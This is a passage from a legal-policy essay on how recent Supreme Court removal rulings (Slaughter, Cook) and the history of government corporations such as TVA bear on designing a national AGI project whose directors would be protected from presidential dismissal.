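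The decision came fifteen months after the dismissal. Even a director with a winning case could be out of office for much of a wait that long, and an AGI project could complete several training runs in that time.

Roberts began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He argued that the framers knew the weak state governors of the 1780s, who could act only with a council's consent, and deliberately chose a single executive whom voters could blame. In Roberts's view, other officers are therefore the president's assistants, and the president must be able to remove them at will. Otherwise they could use his power against his wishes, and there would in effect be several executives.

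Roberts cited the Decision of 1789 as confirmation. That year, the first House of Representatives debated a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, with a secretary "to be removable by the President". Some members thought the Constitution required the Senate's consent to a dismissal. Others thought Congress could choose whatever rule it liked. A third group, led by James Madison, held that the Constitution already gave the power to the president. Madison's side had the phrase deleted because it might look as though Congress was granting the power. The House added a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary, which implied that the president already had the power. Roberts read this as a recognition that Congress cannot restrict the power, because Congress did not grant it.

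Turning to the FTC itself, Roberts found three of its powers executive:

- It writes rules with the force of law, for instance on what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" business practice.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own hearings, with penalties for those who disobey its orders.
- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. In September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

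Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". An AGI board that licensed private laboratories, fined them or took them to court would clearly be exercising executive power, so its members would not be protected from dismissal. The ruling applies only to offices that hold executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

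The majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Slaughter had proposed that courts accept any reasonable limit on dismissal. Roberts objected that Congress could then remove most of the government, including the Department of Commerce, from the president's control. He also questioned whether shielding agencies from the president produces neutral experts, and quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which said that such agencies tend to fall under the influence of Congress. This second objection matters for any plan to hand AGI to disinterested scientists, whatever the merits of the constitutional argument, because a board that depends on Congress for money and confirmation will listen to committee chairs.

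### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution contains no general removal power and lets Congress create offices. Congress had repeatedly given boards for-cause protection since 1887, when it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. In her view, this record and ninety years of precedent should have decided the case.

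Sotomayor seems to have the better argument about the events of 1789. The House was debating whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, and it did not vote on whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar whose later work Roberts cites in support, wrote in 2006 that the 1789 decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify the president's power. This doesn't help a drafter much now, because lower courts must follow the majority, but it could matter if the Court's membership changes during the project.

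The two sides also disagreed about the Sinking Fund Commission, an early body that a drafter might be tempted to imitate. In 1790 Congress put the chief justice and the vice president on the commission, which managed the national debt, alongside three cabinet secretaries. Sotomayor saw a form of independence in this, because the president could not dismiss the chief justice or the vice president from their main jobs. Roberts answered that the president could still have removed them from the commission. Giving a seat on an AGI board to a judge, or to some other official whose main job is secure, would therefore not stop the president from removing that person from the board.

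She warns that other protections drafters favor, such as party limits and fixed terms, mean little if the president can dismiss leaders at will. He could remove everyone from the other party or end a seven-year term at any time. The FTC had a party limit and seven-year terms, but it was down to two commissioners by the time of the ruling.

### Officers below the board

The justices did not decide how the ruling applies to inferior officers. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to protect inferior officers whom a department head appoints, and *Morrison* upheld protection for the independent counsel a century later. Roberts overruled neither case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies two open questions: whether the president can now dismiss such an officer directly, even though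 someone else made the appointment, and whether Congress can still limit the dismissal at all.

Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, considers *Morrison* effectively overruled. That goes further than the opinion, in which Roberts cites *Morrison* as evidence that the Court had already moved away from *Humphrey's Executor*. Chemerinsky thinks the justices might still distinguish principal officers from inferior officers and ordinary employees. But the majority's reasoning could also threaten subordinates' protections, because Roberts relied on Madison's image of a chain of dependence from the lowest officers up to the president, and an inferior officer whom nobody may dismiss breaks that chain too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his argument extended to inferior officers.

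Before 2026 the Court had described the exception as covering only inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". The chief executive of an AGI project would have a great deal of administrative authority, directing thousands of people and billions of dollars of computing. An official whose only job was to check that each safety case was complete, or to investigate and report on accidents, would fit the description much better.

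### Four ways to arrange protection

Congress could create an AGI board with nine directors, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board would license private laboratories, so its members would exercise executive power. It would also appoint the chief executive and could reverse his decisions. Congress could give for-cause protection to the board, the chief executive, both or neither.

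| Board | Chief executive | Likely ruling | Who has protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Void as written | Possibly the chief executive |
| At will | Protected | Arguable, but weak | The chief executive, if the court upholds it |
| Protected | At will | Void | Nobody |
| At will | At will | Valid | Nobody |

Protecting both the directors and the chief executive would copy the accounting board's structure, which now has two defects. *Slaughter* rules out protection for the directors, and *Free Enterprise Fund* rules it out for a chief executive who serves under protected directors. Removing the directors' protection may cure both defects. In 2010 the Supreme Court removed the lower layer of protection because *Humphrey's Executor* still supported the upper one. A court today would start with the directors. Once the president could dismiss them at will, the chief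 executive would have only one layer of protection, and its validity would depend on the law of inferior officers.

A charter that protects only the chief executive from the start is in the same position. Its defenders can cite *Perkins* and *Morrison*, which lower courts may not treat as overruled. The breadth of the chief executive's job weighs against the protection, as does the trend in the Supreme Court's removal rulings since 2010, apart from the one on the Federal Reserve. I expect the protection to fail in court for a chief executive and to have a fair chance for the accident investigator.

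Even if the courts upheld the chief executive's protection, the president could still overrule him through the board. To remain an inferior officer, the chief executive must have superiors who can reverse his decisions. Suppose he refuses to start a training run that the president wants. The president can tell the directors to overrule him and dismiss those who refuse, until the board gives the order. The chief executive keeps his job, but the training run goes ahead. If the charter instead makes his refusal final, he starts to look like a principal officer, as the railroad arbitrator did in the Amtrak litigation, and *Slaughter* then applies to him directly. The protection would still have some use, because a chief executive who is hard to dismiss can put his objections in writing and tell Congress about them, and the president has to act through a board whose votes leave a record.

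Until 2026, the conventional design protected the board from dismissal and left the chief executive removable at will. The accounting board ruling left the SEC and its subordinates in the same arrangement. This design now fails because the directors' protection fails. After a court challenge, such a charter would probably have the same legal effect as one that offered no protection.

The version without protection from dismissal is safe in court, and Congress can combine it with limits on what the board may do. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring supermajority votes and setting quorum rules, which stop a board from acting with too few members. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Courts might be less willing to accept a rule written to frustrate presidents at a single agency, but the president would still have the power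 of dismissal.

The effect of such a rule depends on whether it requires a share of the directors in office or a fixed number of votes. Suppose the charter requires a two-thirds vote to approve a large training run, five of the nine directors favor the run, and the president dismisses the four who oppose it. If the rule is two-thirds of the directors in office, the remaining five can approve the run immediately. If the rule is six votes regardless of vacancies, they are one vote short until the Senate confirms a new director. The six-vote rule works without a for-cause clause, and dismissals make approval harder under it.

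This protection is weaker when the president's party controls the Senate, because he may not have to wait long for it to confirm his nominees. He might also fill a seat while the Senate is in recess, as happened at Amtrak. He could also paralyze the project by leaving seats empty. Someone whose main fear is a president who misuses AGI will prefer a stalled project to one the president controls, while someone who worries more about losing a race with China will prefer the opposite.

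### When the protection falls and the powers remain

If the directors' protection from dismissal is unlawful, courts will usually strike down only that clause and leave the rest of the law in force, unless Congress would evidently have preferred no law at all. The D.C. Circuit did this in the Amtrak case. In *Seila Law*, seven of the nine justices agreed that the consumer bureau should continue with a director whom the president could dismiss. On the day of the *Collins* decision, President Joe Biden moved to replace the housing agency's director, a Trump appointee, and the agency kept its powers throughout.

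Bader criticized this habit in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, complaining that the justices had left most of Sarbanes-Oxley in place even though its central provisions violated the separation of powers. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor made a related point from the other side, arguing that Congress had given the FTC its powers because it expected the commission to be independent. She cited a 1941 history, according to which nobody had proposed a commission without independence. Roberts replied in a footnote that this point bears on severance and that the dissenters could raise it in a case where severance was at issue. None of the recent removal rulings has closed an agency.

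Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that the powers Congress gave to independent agencies still exist and have "just been reassigned to the President". Congress can't easily take them back, because a president will probably veto any bill that reduces his authority. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to recover a power it granted by simple majority.

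A charter that protects the project's leaders from dismissal could therefore leave a president stronger than if Congress had never written it. Congress might give the project first claim on advanced chips, the right to inspect private laboratories and the power to license large training runs, with some members voting for this only because nine protected experts will be in charge. If a court then strikes down the protection, the project keeps the chips and the powers, but the president can dismiss its directors at will.

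Congress can write the charter with this outcome in mind. The simplest way is to give the board only those powers that Congress would be willing to see the president hold. A bolder way is to provide that if the directors' protection is incompatible with one of their powers, the power lapses and the protection stays. In 2010 the Court acknowledged that it could have solved the accounting board's problem by removing enough of its duties or making it an advisory panel, but Roberts considered such editing a job for Congress. This clause would let Congress do it in advance. An AGI board with such a charter would lose its licensing authority in court but could keep running its own laboratory with protected directors, provided that running the laboratory isn't itself an executive power.

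If it is, no protected version of the board can be saved, and the charter needs a different fallback. If a court strikes down the directors' protection, the charter could bar the project from training any model above a stated amount of computation until Congress passes a new law. Courts would probably respect a clear instruction to do this. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), a plurality of the justices wrote that courts should normally follow a statute's text on which parts survive, including a clause that makes parts fall together. The president might argue that the clause punishes him for using a power the Constitution gives him, and no decision settles whether that argument would work.

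Such a clause would give a hostile president, or a rival company with standing to sue, a way to try to halt the project by challenging the protection. But it would reverse the problem that Gorsuch described. A president who wanted to resume large training runs would have to persuade both houses of Congress to pass a bill, whereas without the clause his opponents would need two-thirds of each house to stop him.

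## Keeping executive power out of the entity

A charter clause that gives up a board's licensing authority to keep its protection from dismissal works only if the rest of the board's work is not executive. A drafter could avoid needing that clause by giving the board no executive power in the first place. The removal rule in *Slaughter* covers officers who exercise the president's power. If the directors of an AGI laboratory have none of that power, Congress may be able to protect them from dismissal even if the president appoints them and a court considers the laboratory part of the government.

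### What *Slaughter* left open

Chief Justice Roberts did not define executive power. He wrote in Part III-B of his opinion that the Supreme Court did not need to, because the FTC's work was so clearly executive. He then named two kinds of work that the ruling might not cover.

One is work that involves no governmental power. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive "or even sovereign" power, and gave three examples of bodies chartered by Congress: the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University, and the Society of American Florists and Ornamental Horticulturalists. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Under *Buckley*, suing people who break the law is executive, but a body that only investigates and informs may be helping Congress legislate.

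The other is work that the government has traditionally handled outside the executive branch. Roberts's example was the Federal Reserve, and he gave great weight to what the earliest Congresses and presidents did. He also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court.

A Lawfare commentary on both removal rulings describes two courses the justices could have taken. They could have held only that the FTC has become more powerful since 1935, which would have spared boards with limited authority, or they could have ended removal protection for everyone in the executive branch. Roberts's opinion falls between the two. He rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive, so a board with a little executive power is no safer than the FTC. But he accepted that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not come under the removal rule.

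Five justices joined Part III-B. Thomas, the sixth member of the majority, did not, and wrote no opinion explaining why. Roberts did not need Part III-B to decide the case, because the FTC would have lost under any definition, so a later Court could read it narrowly. Anyone relying on it should check how lower courts have applied it since July 2026.

### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025, Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she sued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to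 suspend that order. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, who had voted against Slaughter, joined the three justices who had dissented in her case.

The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the governors' protection, but Roberts upheld it anyway to avoid leaving the public in doubt about the Federal Reserve's status. His reasons were historical. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless. It then set up the Bank of North America, which the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Congress chartered the similarly structured First Bank of the United States in 1791. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors. The president appointed and could remove five, and the stockholders chose the other 20. Alexander Hamilton had argued that people would not trust a national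 bank if they suspected the government of using it for short-term needs.

Roberts admitted that the Federal Reserve has more power than those banks had. He considered it enough that the Federal Reserve, like them, follows the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. In a footnote he added that the ruling does not imply Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Congress therefore could not protect an AGI regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

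The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegation was enough to dismiss Cook. The government had argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counts as cause, while Cook had argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility does. Roberts rejected both positions and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

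Cook won on procedural grounds. Roberts held that when Congress gives an officer a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, the president must explain the evidence to the officer, provide a way to respond and set a deadline, all before making a final decision. A written exchange can be enough, but Trump's social media post demanding that Cook resign was not. He may try again to remove her if he follows these steps.

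An AGI charter could use the same wording, but it would not bring all the same benefits. The right to notice and a hearing comes from the fixed term and the words "for cause", so it should apply to any validly protected director. But Roberts tied the high threshold for cause to the Federal Reserve's unusual history, and a court might set a lower one for an AGI project. A drafter should therefore list the permitted causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could list them even for the Federal Reserve, and could also specify how a hearing must work.

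Cook also kept her seat for the ten months before the dispute was decided, whereas Slaughter was out of office for most of her case. An AGI director in Cook's position could keep voting on training runs. Whether a court would allow this depends largely on whether her work is executive. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the justices let the dismissals of two other officials take effect during their lawsuits, reasoning that the government faces a greater risk when a dismissed officer keeps exercising executive power than the officer faces from being unable to work.

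### The objections of Thomas and Barrett

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the historical comparison fails because the First and Second Banks had no sovereign power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or hold their reserves. Hamilton had defended the First Bank by arguing that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, by contrast, makes rules for private banks, imposes penalties and bans individuals from banking. Thomas would have held that under *Slaughter* the president can dismiss its members for any reason.

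Roberts answered that the early banks acted as a watchdog over state banks. They discouraged reckless lending largely through their own business, by collecting state banks' notes and demanding payment in coin. Thomas therefore seems right that the early banks had no legal authority over others, though they had considerable influence.

His objection helps the case for an independent AGI laboratory. If the early banks could be independent because they managed only their own property, an organization that manages only its own computers and models might be able to as well. A laboratory resembles the First Bank in this respect more closely than the Federal Reserve does. The comparison is weaker on appointments, because presidents chose a fifth of the Second Bank's directors, whereas the president would appoint at least a majority of a governmental AGI board.

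Justice Barrett would have left the constitutional question for another case because the government had not raised it. She also saw "serious tension" between *Slaughter*, which announced a rule without exceptions, and *Cook*, which made an exception. She asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers relate to monetary policy and whether history might justify exceptions for other bodies, but the majority did not answer either question.

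Lawyers advising on the rulings have been cautious about further exceptions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve "perhaps even a unique exception". The Congressional Research Service describes it as the only one so far and expects that the justices might look for founding-era parallels before allowing another. The exception's limits within the Federal Reserve are also unclear. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* asks whether it covers the presidents of the regional reserve banks. A 2019 Justice Department analysis considered them inferior officers whom the Board could dismiss without cause.

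### The case that an AGI laboratory qualifies

The FTC's powers counted as executive because the agency uses them to carry out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A laboratory that runs experiments, trains models and sells access to them does not regulate anyone. Customers who dislike its terms can decline to buy, and a company that never deals with it has no obligations to it.

Private companies need no government authority to do the same work, and it is hard to see how an activity open to anyone could be part of a power the Constitution gives the president alone. A charter from Congress doesn't make the activity executive either, since Georgetown University has one. The early national banks had federal charters, public purposes and partial federal ownership, yet even Justice Thomas, who takes the broadest view of the president's removal power, says they had no executive power.

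Roberts's worry about officers who use the president's power against his wishes also has less force here. A laboratory director who refuses to train a model is not using presidential power or preventing the president from enforcing the law. The president can still apply export controls to the laboratory, prosecute its staff for crimes and ask Congress to change its charter.

This argument might win a majority. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would probably accept it, since they would have allowed Congress to protect even the FTC. It would then need two more votes, and all five justices who joined Part III-B have agreed that some offices carry no executive power.

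### The case that it does not

The argument assumes that work which binds no private party cannot be executive. Roberts described one situation in which an agency exercises executive power, but he did not say it was the only one, and his own historical examples suggest there are others. The secretary of foreign affairs, whose office Congress debated in 1789, dealt mainly with foreign governments. Frank Myers, whose dismissal led to the 1926 ruling, ran a post office, which sold a service to the public. Yet even Slaughter's side conceded that a postmaster's functions are "purely executive".

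A defender of the laboratory can reply that the Post Office was a cabinet department with a legal monopoly on carrying letters. The reply is reasonable, but it limits what a national AGI project can be, because the argument is safest when the project is one developer among several. If Congress made the project the only organization allowed to develop AGI, someone would have to stop everyone else from developing it, and a court would be more likely to see the project as an arm of the state.

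The project's purpose could also count against its independence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its AGI program as part of a race with China and wanted the defense secretary to give it top priority for supplies. If Congress justified a charter that way, the government's lawyers would quote the justification to argue that the project was part of national defense, where the president is commander in chief. They would have a precedent in the national armories, which Congress authorized in 1794 to make and store weapons and put under the president's direction. A court that regarded advanced AI as a strategic weapon might find the armories a closer parallel than the First Bank.

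Work with foreign governments creates a similar problem. A laboratory that decided which allies could use the most capable models would be conducting something close to foreign policy, even if it acted only through sales. A federal appeals court has taken the view that the U.S. Institute of Peace exercises executive power through its work abroad, although it does not regulate anyone.

The laboratory could not easily rely on the historical exception either. No institution of the 1790s did anything like training an AI model. A lawyer could cite the First Bank more generally, as proof that Congress may keep a dangerous tool out of politicians' hands, but that reasoning would also cover nuclear weapons. Roberts confined the principle in *Cook* to monetary policy. A drafter should rely on the entity's lack of executive power and treat history as supporting evidence at most.

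On balance, the argument is good for a laboratory that resembles a university, but it weakens as the project takes on the work of a defense agency. It therefore has to be tested separately for each function Congress might assign to the project.

### Five functions

Suppose a governmental AGI project has a board of nine presidential appointees who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The table gives estimates of how this removal protection would fare if the function in each row were the most governmental thing the project did.

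| Function | Is it executive? | Prospects for the protection | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Probably not | Good | The project depends on other laboratories' science |
| Training a frontier model | Probably not, if the project obtains its chips like any other buyer | Fair | The project no longer develops AGI |
| Selling access | Disputed | Fair, but worse if sales serve foreign policy | The project depends on Congress for money |
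| Licensing other developers | Yes | Very poor | The board cannot stop a reckless rival |
| Running military or intelligence systems | Yes | Very poor | The board cannot control how the government uses AI |

Basic research is the easiest function to defend, because scientists at Georgetown also study how models work and publish what they find. Reports to Congress on the dangers of new models would fit the informative work that *Buckley* described. Giving federal grants to outside researchers is riskier, because *Buckley* also held that only officers of the United States may decide who is eligible for certain federal funds. The project can avoid this risk by spending its budget on its own laboratories and leaving grants to an existing agency.

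A dispute over the head of the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, may show how far courts will go to protect officials outside the usual executive departments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court left in place an order keeping Shira Perlmutter in that post while she challenges her removal, but said it was not ruling on the merits.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is legally much like research on a larger scale. When the directors accept or reject a safety case, they bind only their own staff. The risk of giving the project executive power comes from its need for chips, land and electricity. If the directors could require a chipmaker to fill the project's orders before those of other customers, a company that refused would be breaking federal law, and the project would be exercising power over a private party. It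 would also be exercising such power if the directors could take land for a data center without the owner's consent.

The charter could instead let the defense or commerce secretary place priority orders on the project's behalf. That would keep the power out of the laboratory but make its supplies depend on someone the president can dismiss. Buying on the open market would be slower and more expensive, but would avoid that dependence.

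Private AI companies sell access every day, and turning away a dangerous customer is an ordinary business decision. The main obstacle is the postmaster precedent. The charter can weaken the comparison to the postmaster by giving the project no monopoly and placing it outside any department. It should also let the officials who run export controls decide which countries may buy access. The project would then be unable to reward allies or deny its models to a government the president favors, but it would keep its revenue, and with it some independence from federal funding.

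The argument fails for licensing, which gives the board power over private parties even if few companies need a license. Congress could not protect the directors from removal as managers of the laboratory while leaving them removable as regulators, because each director holds only one office. It would have to give the licensing power to a separate agency and accept that the president can dismiss that agency's leaders.

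That is a loss for anyone who wants the project to make AGI development safer. The board could halt its own training run on safety grounds, and a private rival could then start the same run with the agency's approval. The president could also use the agency against the project by having it refuse to license the project's next model. To prevent this, Congress could exempt the project from licensing, or write specific criteria into the law and let the project appeal a refusal in court. The project's experts could still give the agency nonbinding advice.

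A protected board is even less suited to running military or intelligence systems. If the directors controlled systems that selected targets or intercepted communications, they would be making decisions that belong to the commander in chief. The project would have to supply models to the Defense Department and let the department operate them.

Leaving this function out creates the largest gap in the approach. A president who wants to use AI to hold on to power would need it most in the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Once the Defense Department has a copy of a model, the laboratory's directors have no legal way to stop the president from using it, however secure their jobs are. They would keep more control if the model ran only on the project's computers, where they could cut off access, but the project would then be close to running a military system itself.

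Congress could address part of this gap by prohibiting every department from deploying an AI system loyal to a particular person, with criminal penalties for officials who do so. To deploy such a system, a president would have to break that law or persuade others to, no matter who controlled the laboratory. Enforcement would still depend on prosecutors whom the president can dismiss, and he could pardon anyone they convicted.

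### Keeping new powers out

A project that begins with no executive power could acquire some later. An intelligence agency might ask the project's scientists to decide which private models were safe for government use, or a department might hire the project to inspect companies' data centers. Each agreement could look harmless and bring in money, but it would give the president's lawyers another reason to argue that the directors' work is executive. The charter should therefore bar the project from accepting any duty to make binding decisions about outsiders, whether by contract or under an executive order.

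The charter cannot stop a later Congress from giving the entity enforcement duties by statute. A president who wanted control of the project could support a popular bill that made the entity enforce a minor safety rule, and then claim the right to dismiss its directors. It would help if the charter said that any power that conflicts with the directors' protection from removal lapses and the protection stays, but the later Congress could override that clause too. Members of Congress who wanted to preserve the project's independence would have to give even minor enforcement work to another agency.

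## Setting up a government corporation

Congress could house an AGI laboratory in a government corporation, the form it has used for electric power, mail and passenger trains. A government corporation can earn its own income and be exempt from many of the rules that slow ordinary agencies. These advantages did little to protect the leaders of federal corporations when President Trump wanted to remove them in 2025 and 2026.

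### An act for each corporation

Anyone can form a private company by filing papers with a state, but the federal government has no general incorporation statute. Each government corporation needs its own act of Congress, which serves as its charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* (2011) counted 17 of them and found no two completely alike. Some sat inside a cabinet department, and two had no board of directors. Someone drafting a charter for an AGI corporation therefore has no standard rule for who may dismiss its leaders.

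The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 adds some common rules. Congress passed it after the federal government had created many corporations during the Depression and the Second World War, including some that agencies had set up themselves under state law. Under 31 U.S.C. § 9102, an agency may now establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. The Commerce Department invoked this rule in 2025 against Natcast, a nonprofit that ran a federal chip research program.

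A president therefore cannot create an AGI corporation by executive order. The rule also covers acquiring a corporation, which matters now that the administration is buying shares in companies. The Commerce Department would need specific authority from Congress to take over an AI company and run the national project through it. A small passive stake probably falls outside the rule, because the company would not be acting as an agency.

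The Control Act divides corporations into wholly owned and mixed-ownership ones. It does so by listing them by name, without defining either group. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is on the wholly owned list and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, is on the mixed-ownership list. The Postal Service is on neither. Congress would have to decide where to put an AGI corporation, with these consequences:

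- A wholly owned corporation must send the president a "business-type budget" every year. It covers the corporation's finances, planned operations, borrowing and any appropriation it needs. The president can revise it before sending it to Congress.
- A mixed-ownership corporation does not have to submit that budget.
- Both kinds need a yearly audit. The corporation's inspector general carries it out or chooses an outside auditor.
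- The Treasury secretary sets the terms on which either kind sells bonds to the public, unless Congress makes an exception.

The budget rule gives the president a say in a corporation's plans even if the corporation costs taxpayers nothing. Congress could avoid this by leaving the AGI corporation off the wholly owned list, but Congress would then see less of the project's finances. To make up for that, the charter could set its own budget rule, for example by requiring the corporation to send its budget to Congress and the president on the same day.

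Adding private shareholders, who would want a say in the project, may not shield it from the president. A corporation can still be governmental under *Lebron* if the government has the permanent right to appoint most of its directors, even when private investors own some of the shares. If private owners get control instead, the government may lose its power over the board, and the project may stop serving its public purpose. The Congressional Research Service describes how this happened to the U.S. Enrichment Corporation, which took over the Energy Department's uranium plants in 1993.

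The government sold the corporation to private investors in 1998 for about $1.9 billion. Congress still wanted it to buy uranium from dismantled Russian weapons at above-market prices, and by October 1999 the company was asking Congress for relief. That June, its directors had canceled a laser enrichment technology because they judged it commercially unviable. The Energy Department had spent more than $2 billion on it. Private owners of an AGI company could drop an expensive safety program for the same reason.

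### What the form makes easier

President Harry Truman said in 1948 that a government corporation suits programs that earn revenue, could eventually pay for themselves and have many business transactions with the public. An AGI laboratory would fit this description well once it sold access to its models, but not in its first years, when it would be buying chips and building data centers with little to sell.

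Most government corporations are funded mainly by their customers, so they can hire and spend as demand changes. Congress can cap or redirect their spending but, according to the Congressional Research Service, seldom does. Government corporations can also get exemptions from federal pay limits and the Freedom of Information Act more easily than ordinary agencies can. Congress must grant each exemption, because a corporation is otherwise subject to the laws that govern agencies.

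Purchasing rules were a large part of the appeal of government corporations in the 1990s. Government Executive (1995) quoted a supporter of one new corporation who expected it to buy technology "much more cheaply" under the rules that private companies use. For an AGI project, buying chips in weeks instead of years could matter more than saving money.

TVA has considerable freedom in managing its staff. Its statute lets the board set pay by surveying what comparable employers offer. The statute also requires hiring on merit and bars political tests.

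A government corporation can usually sue and be sued in its own name. This reassures suppliers, who can take a contract dispute to an ordinary court, but it also lets people the corporation harms sue it. The charter of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has a clause allowing such suits. After a TVA power line injured one boater and killed another, Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court in 2019 that TVA can be liable like a private company for its commercial activities. People harmed by an AGI corporation's products could probably sue it if its charter had the same wording.

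None of these freedoms limits the president's power over the board. The Congressional Research Service has described a part-time board of outsiders as a "buffer" between a corporation's managers and the president, but whether the board works as a buffer depends on how easily the president can replace its members.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA is the best test because it is large, old and financially independent. Congress created it in 1933 to control floods and generate electricity in one of the poorest parts of the country, and it now supplies about 10 million people in seven states. The president nominates its nine directors and the Senate confirms them. Under the TVA statute, directors serve five-year terms and the board needs five members for a quorum. A director whose term has expired can stay until a successor takes office, but not beyond the end of the session of Congress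 in which the term expired.

The statute has no for-cause protection for directors. Its section *Officers and employees; nonpolitical appointment; removal for violation* (govinfo) requires the president to dismiss any director he finds guilty of political hiring. The original act also let Congress remove a director by a resolution of both houses. Neither provision expressly bars removal for other reasons.

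The first chairman, Arthur Morgan, argued that they were. He had publicly accused his two fellow directors of dishonesty and then refused to give evidence for the accusation. Roosevelt (1938), in *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman*, reported holding three hearings before dismissing Morgan. Morgan sued for his salary. A trial judge in Knoxville ruled that the power to appoint includes the power to remove, although Time magazine reported that the judge saw "a field of doubt" in the Supreme Court's earlier decisions.

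A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940). It distinguished TVA from the Federal Trade Commission, which made rules and decided cases. TVA built dams, generated electricity and managed government property, and the judges considered this mainly executive work.

That reasoning weakens the argument that the directors of an AGI laboratory can be protected because running a laboratory is not an executive function, since TVA also mostly runs its own equipment and sells what it produces. The laboratory's defenders could respond that the decision is 86 years old and binds courts in only four states. They could add that TVA can take private land for its dams and power lines, a power that an AGI charter could leave out. Even so, the government's lawyers would probably cite this case first.

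Trump also dismissed TVA directors in his first term. In August 2020 he removed the chairman, Skip Thompson, and another director because TVA was replacing some of its technology staff with foreign workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020) reports that he threatened to remove more directors if the hiring continued. TVA then reversed the policy, according to Mattise's *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO* (2025). Trump also demanded a new chief executive paid no more than $500,000 a year, but he had no authority to remove the chief executive directly, according to a report on the Canadian news site CKOM. The chief executive, Jeff Lyash, kept the job until 2025.

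At the start of 2025, TVA's board had six members, all appointed by President Biden. Trump dismissed Michelle Moore on 27 March. In a filing, TVA told investors only that her appointment ended "at the direction of the President of the United States", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board*. Tennessee's two senators had been pressing for new leadership. The board made Don Moul, a longtime TVA manager, chief executive on 31 March, and Trump dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, the next day. Camacho's *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum* (2025) describes Ritch's dismissal as a surprise move, weeks before a vote on long-term energy strategy. Trump dismissed Beth Geer soon afterwards, leaving three directors, according to the environmental group Sierra Club's *Trump's Intervention Leaves TVA Paralyzed Without Board Members* (2025).

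None of the three appears to have sued. Camacho's *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* (2025) called the dismissals "perfectly legal", and the 1940 ruling supports that view.

TVA kept operating for nine months without a quorum. Its bylaws, which Nashville Scene quoted, do not allow a board without a quorum to start new programs or "change the Corporation's existing direction". Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that handles TVA nominations, said at an October 2025 hearing that without a quorum TVA could not plan new generating capacity, approve large new customers or adopt its long-term resource plan (Capito 2025).

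The Senate confirmed four Trump nominees on 18 December 2025, and T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* reports that they restored the TVA board's quorum on taking office. They first met with the three remaining directors on 11 February 2026, and all seven voted to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants open, drop renewable energy as a priority and end diversity programs. According to Mother Jones' *How Trump appointees derailed a clean energy future* (2026), TVA's planners had recommended closing both plants in 2025, citing Kingston's high cost and poor condition. The board also let xAI double the power it draws from TVA for its Memphis data center.

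The dismissals only partly explain that vote. TVA pointed to rising demand, and data centers already made up 18 percent of its industrial load. The Independent's *US's largest public utility says it now doesn't want to close two coal-fired plants* reports that Moul told investors in May 2025, long before the new directors arrived, that TVA was reconsidering the plants' closure in light of Trump's executive orders on coal. But three directors who might have objected were gone, and WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026) quotes a TVA vice president as saying that without Trump the staff could not have recommended keeping the coal plants.

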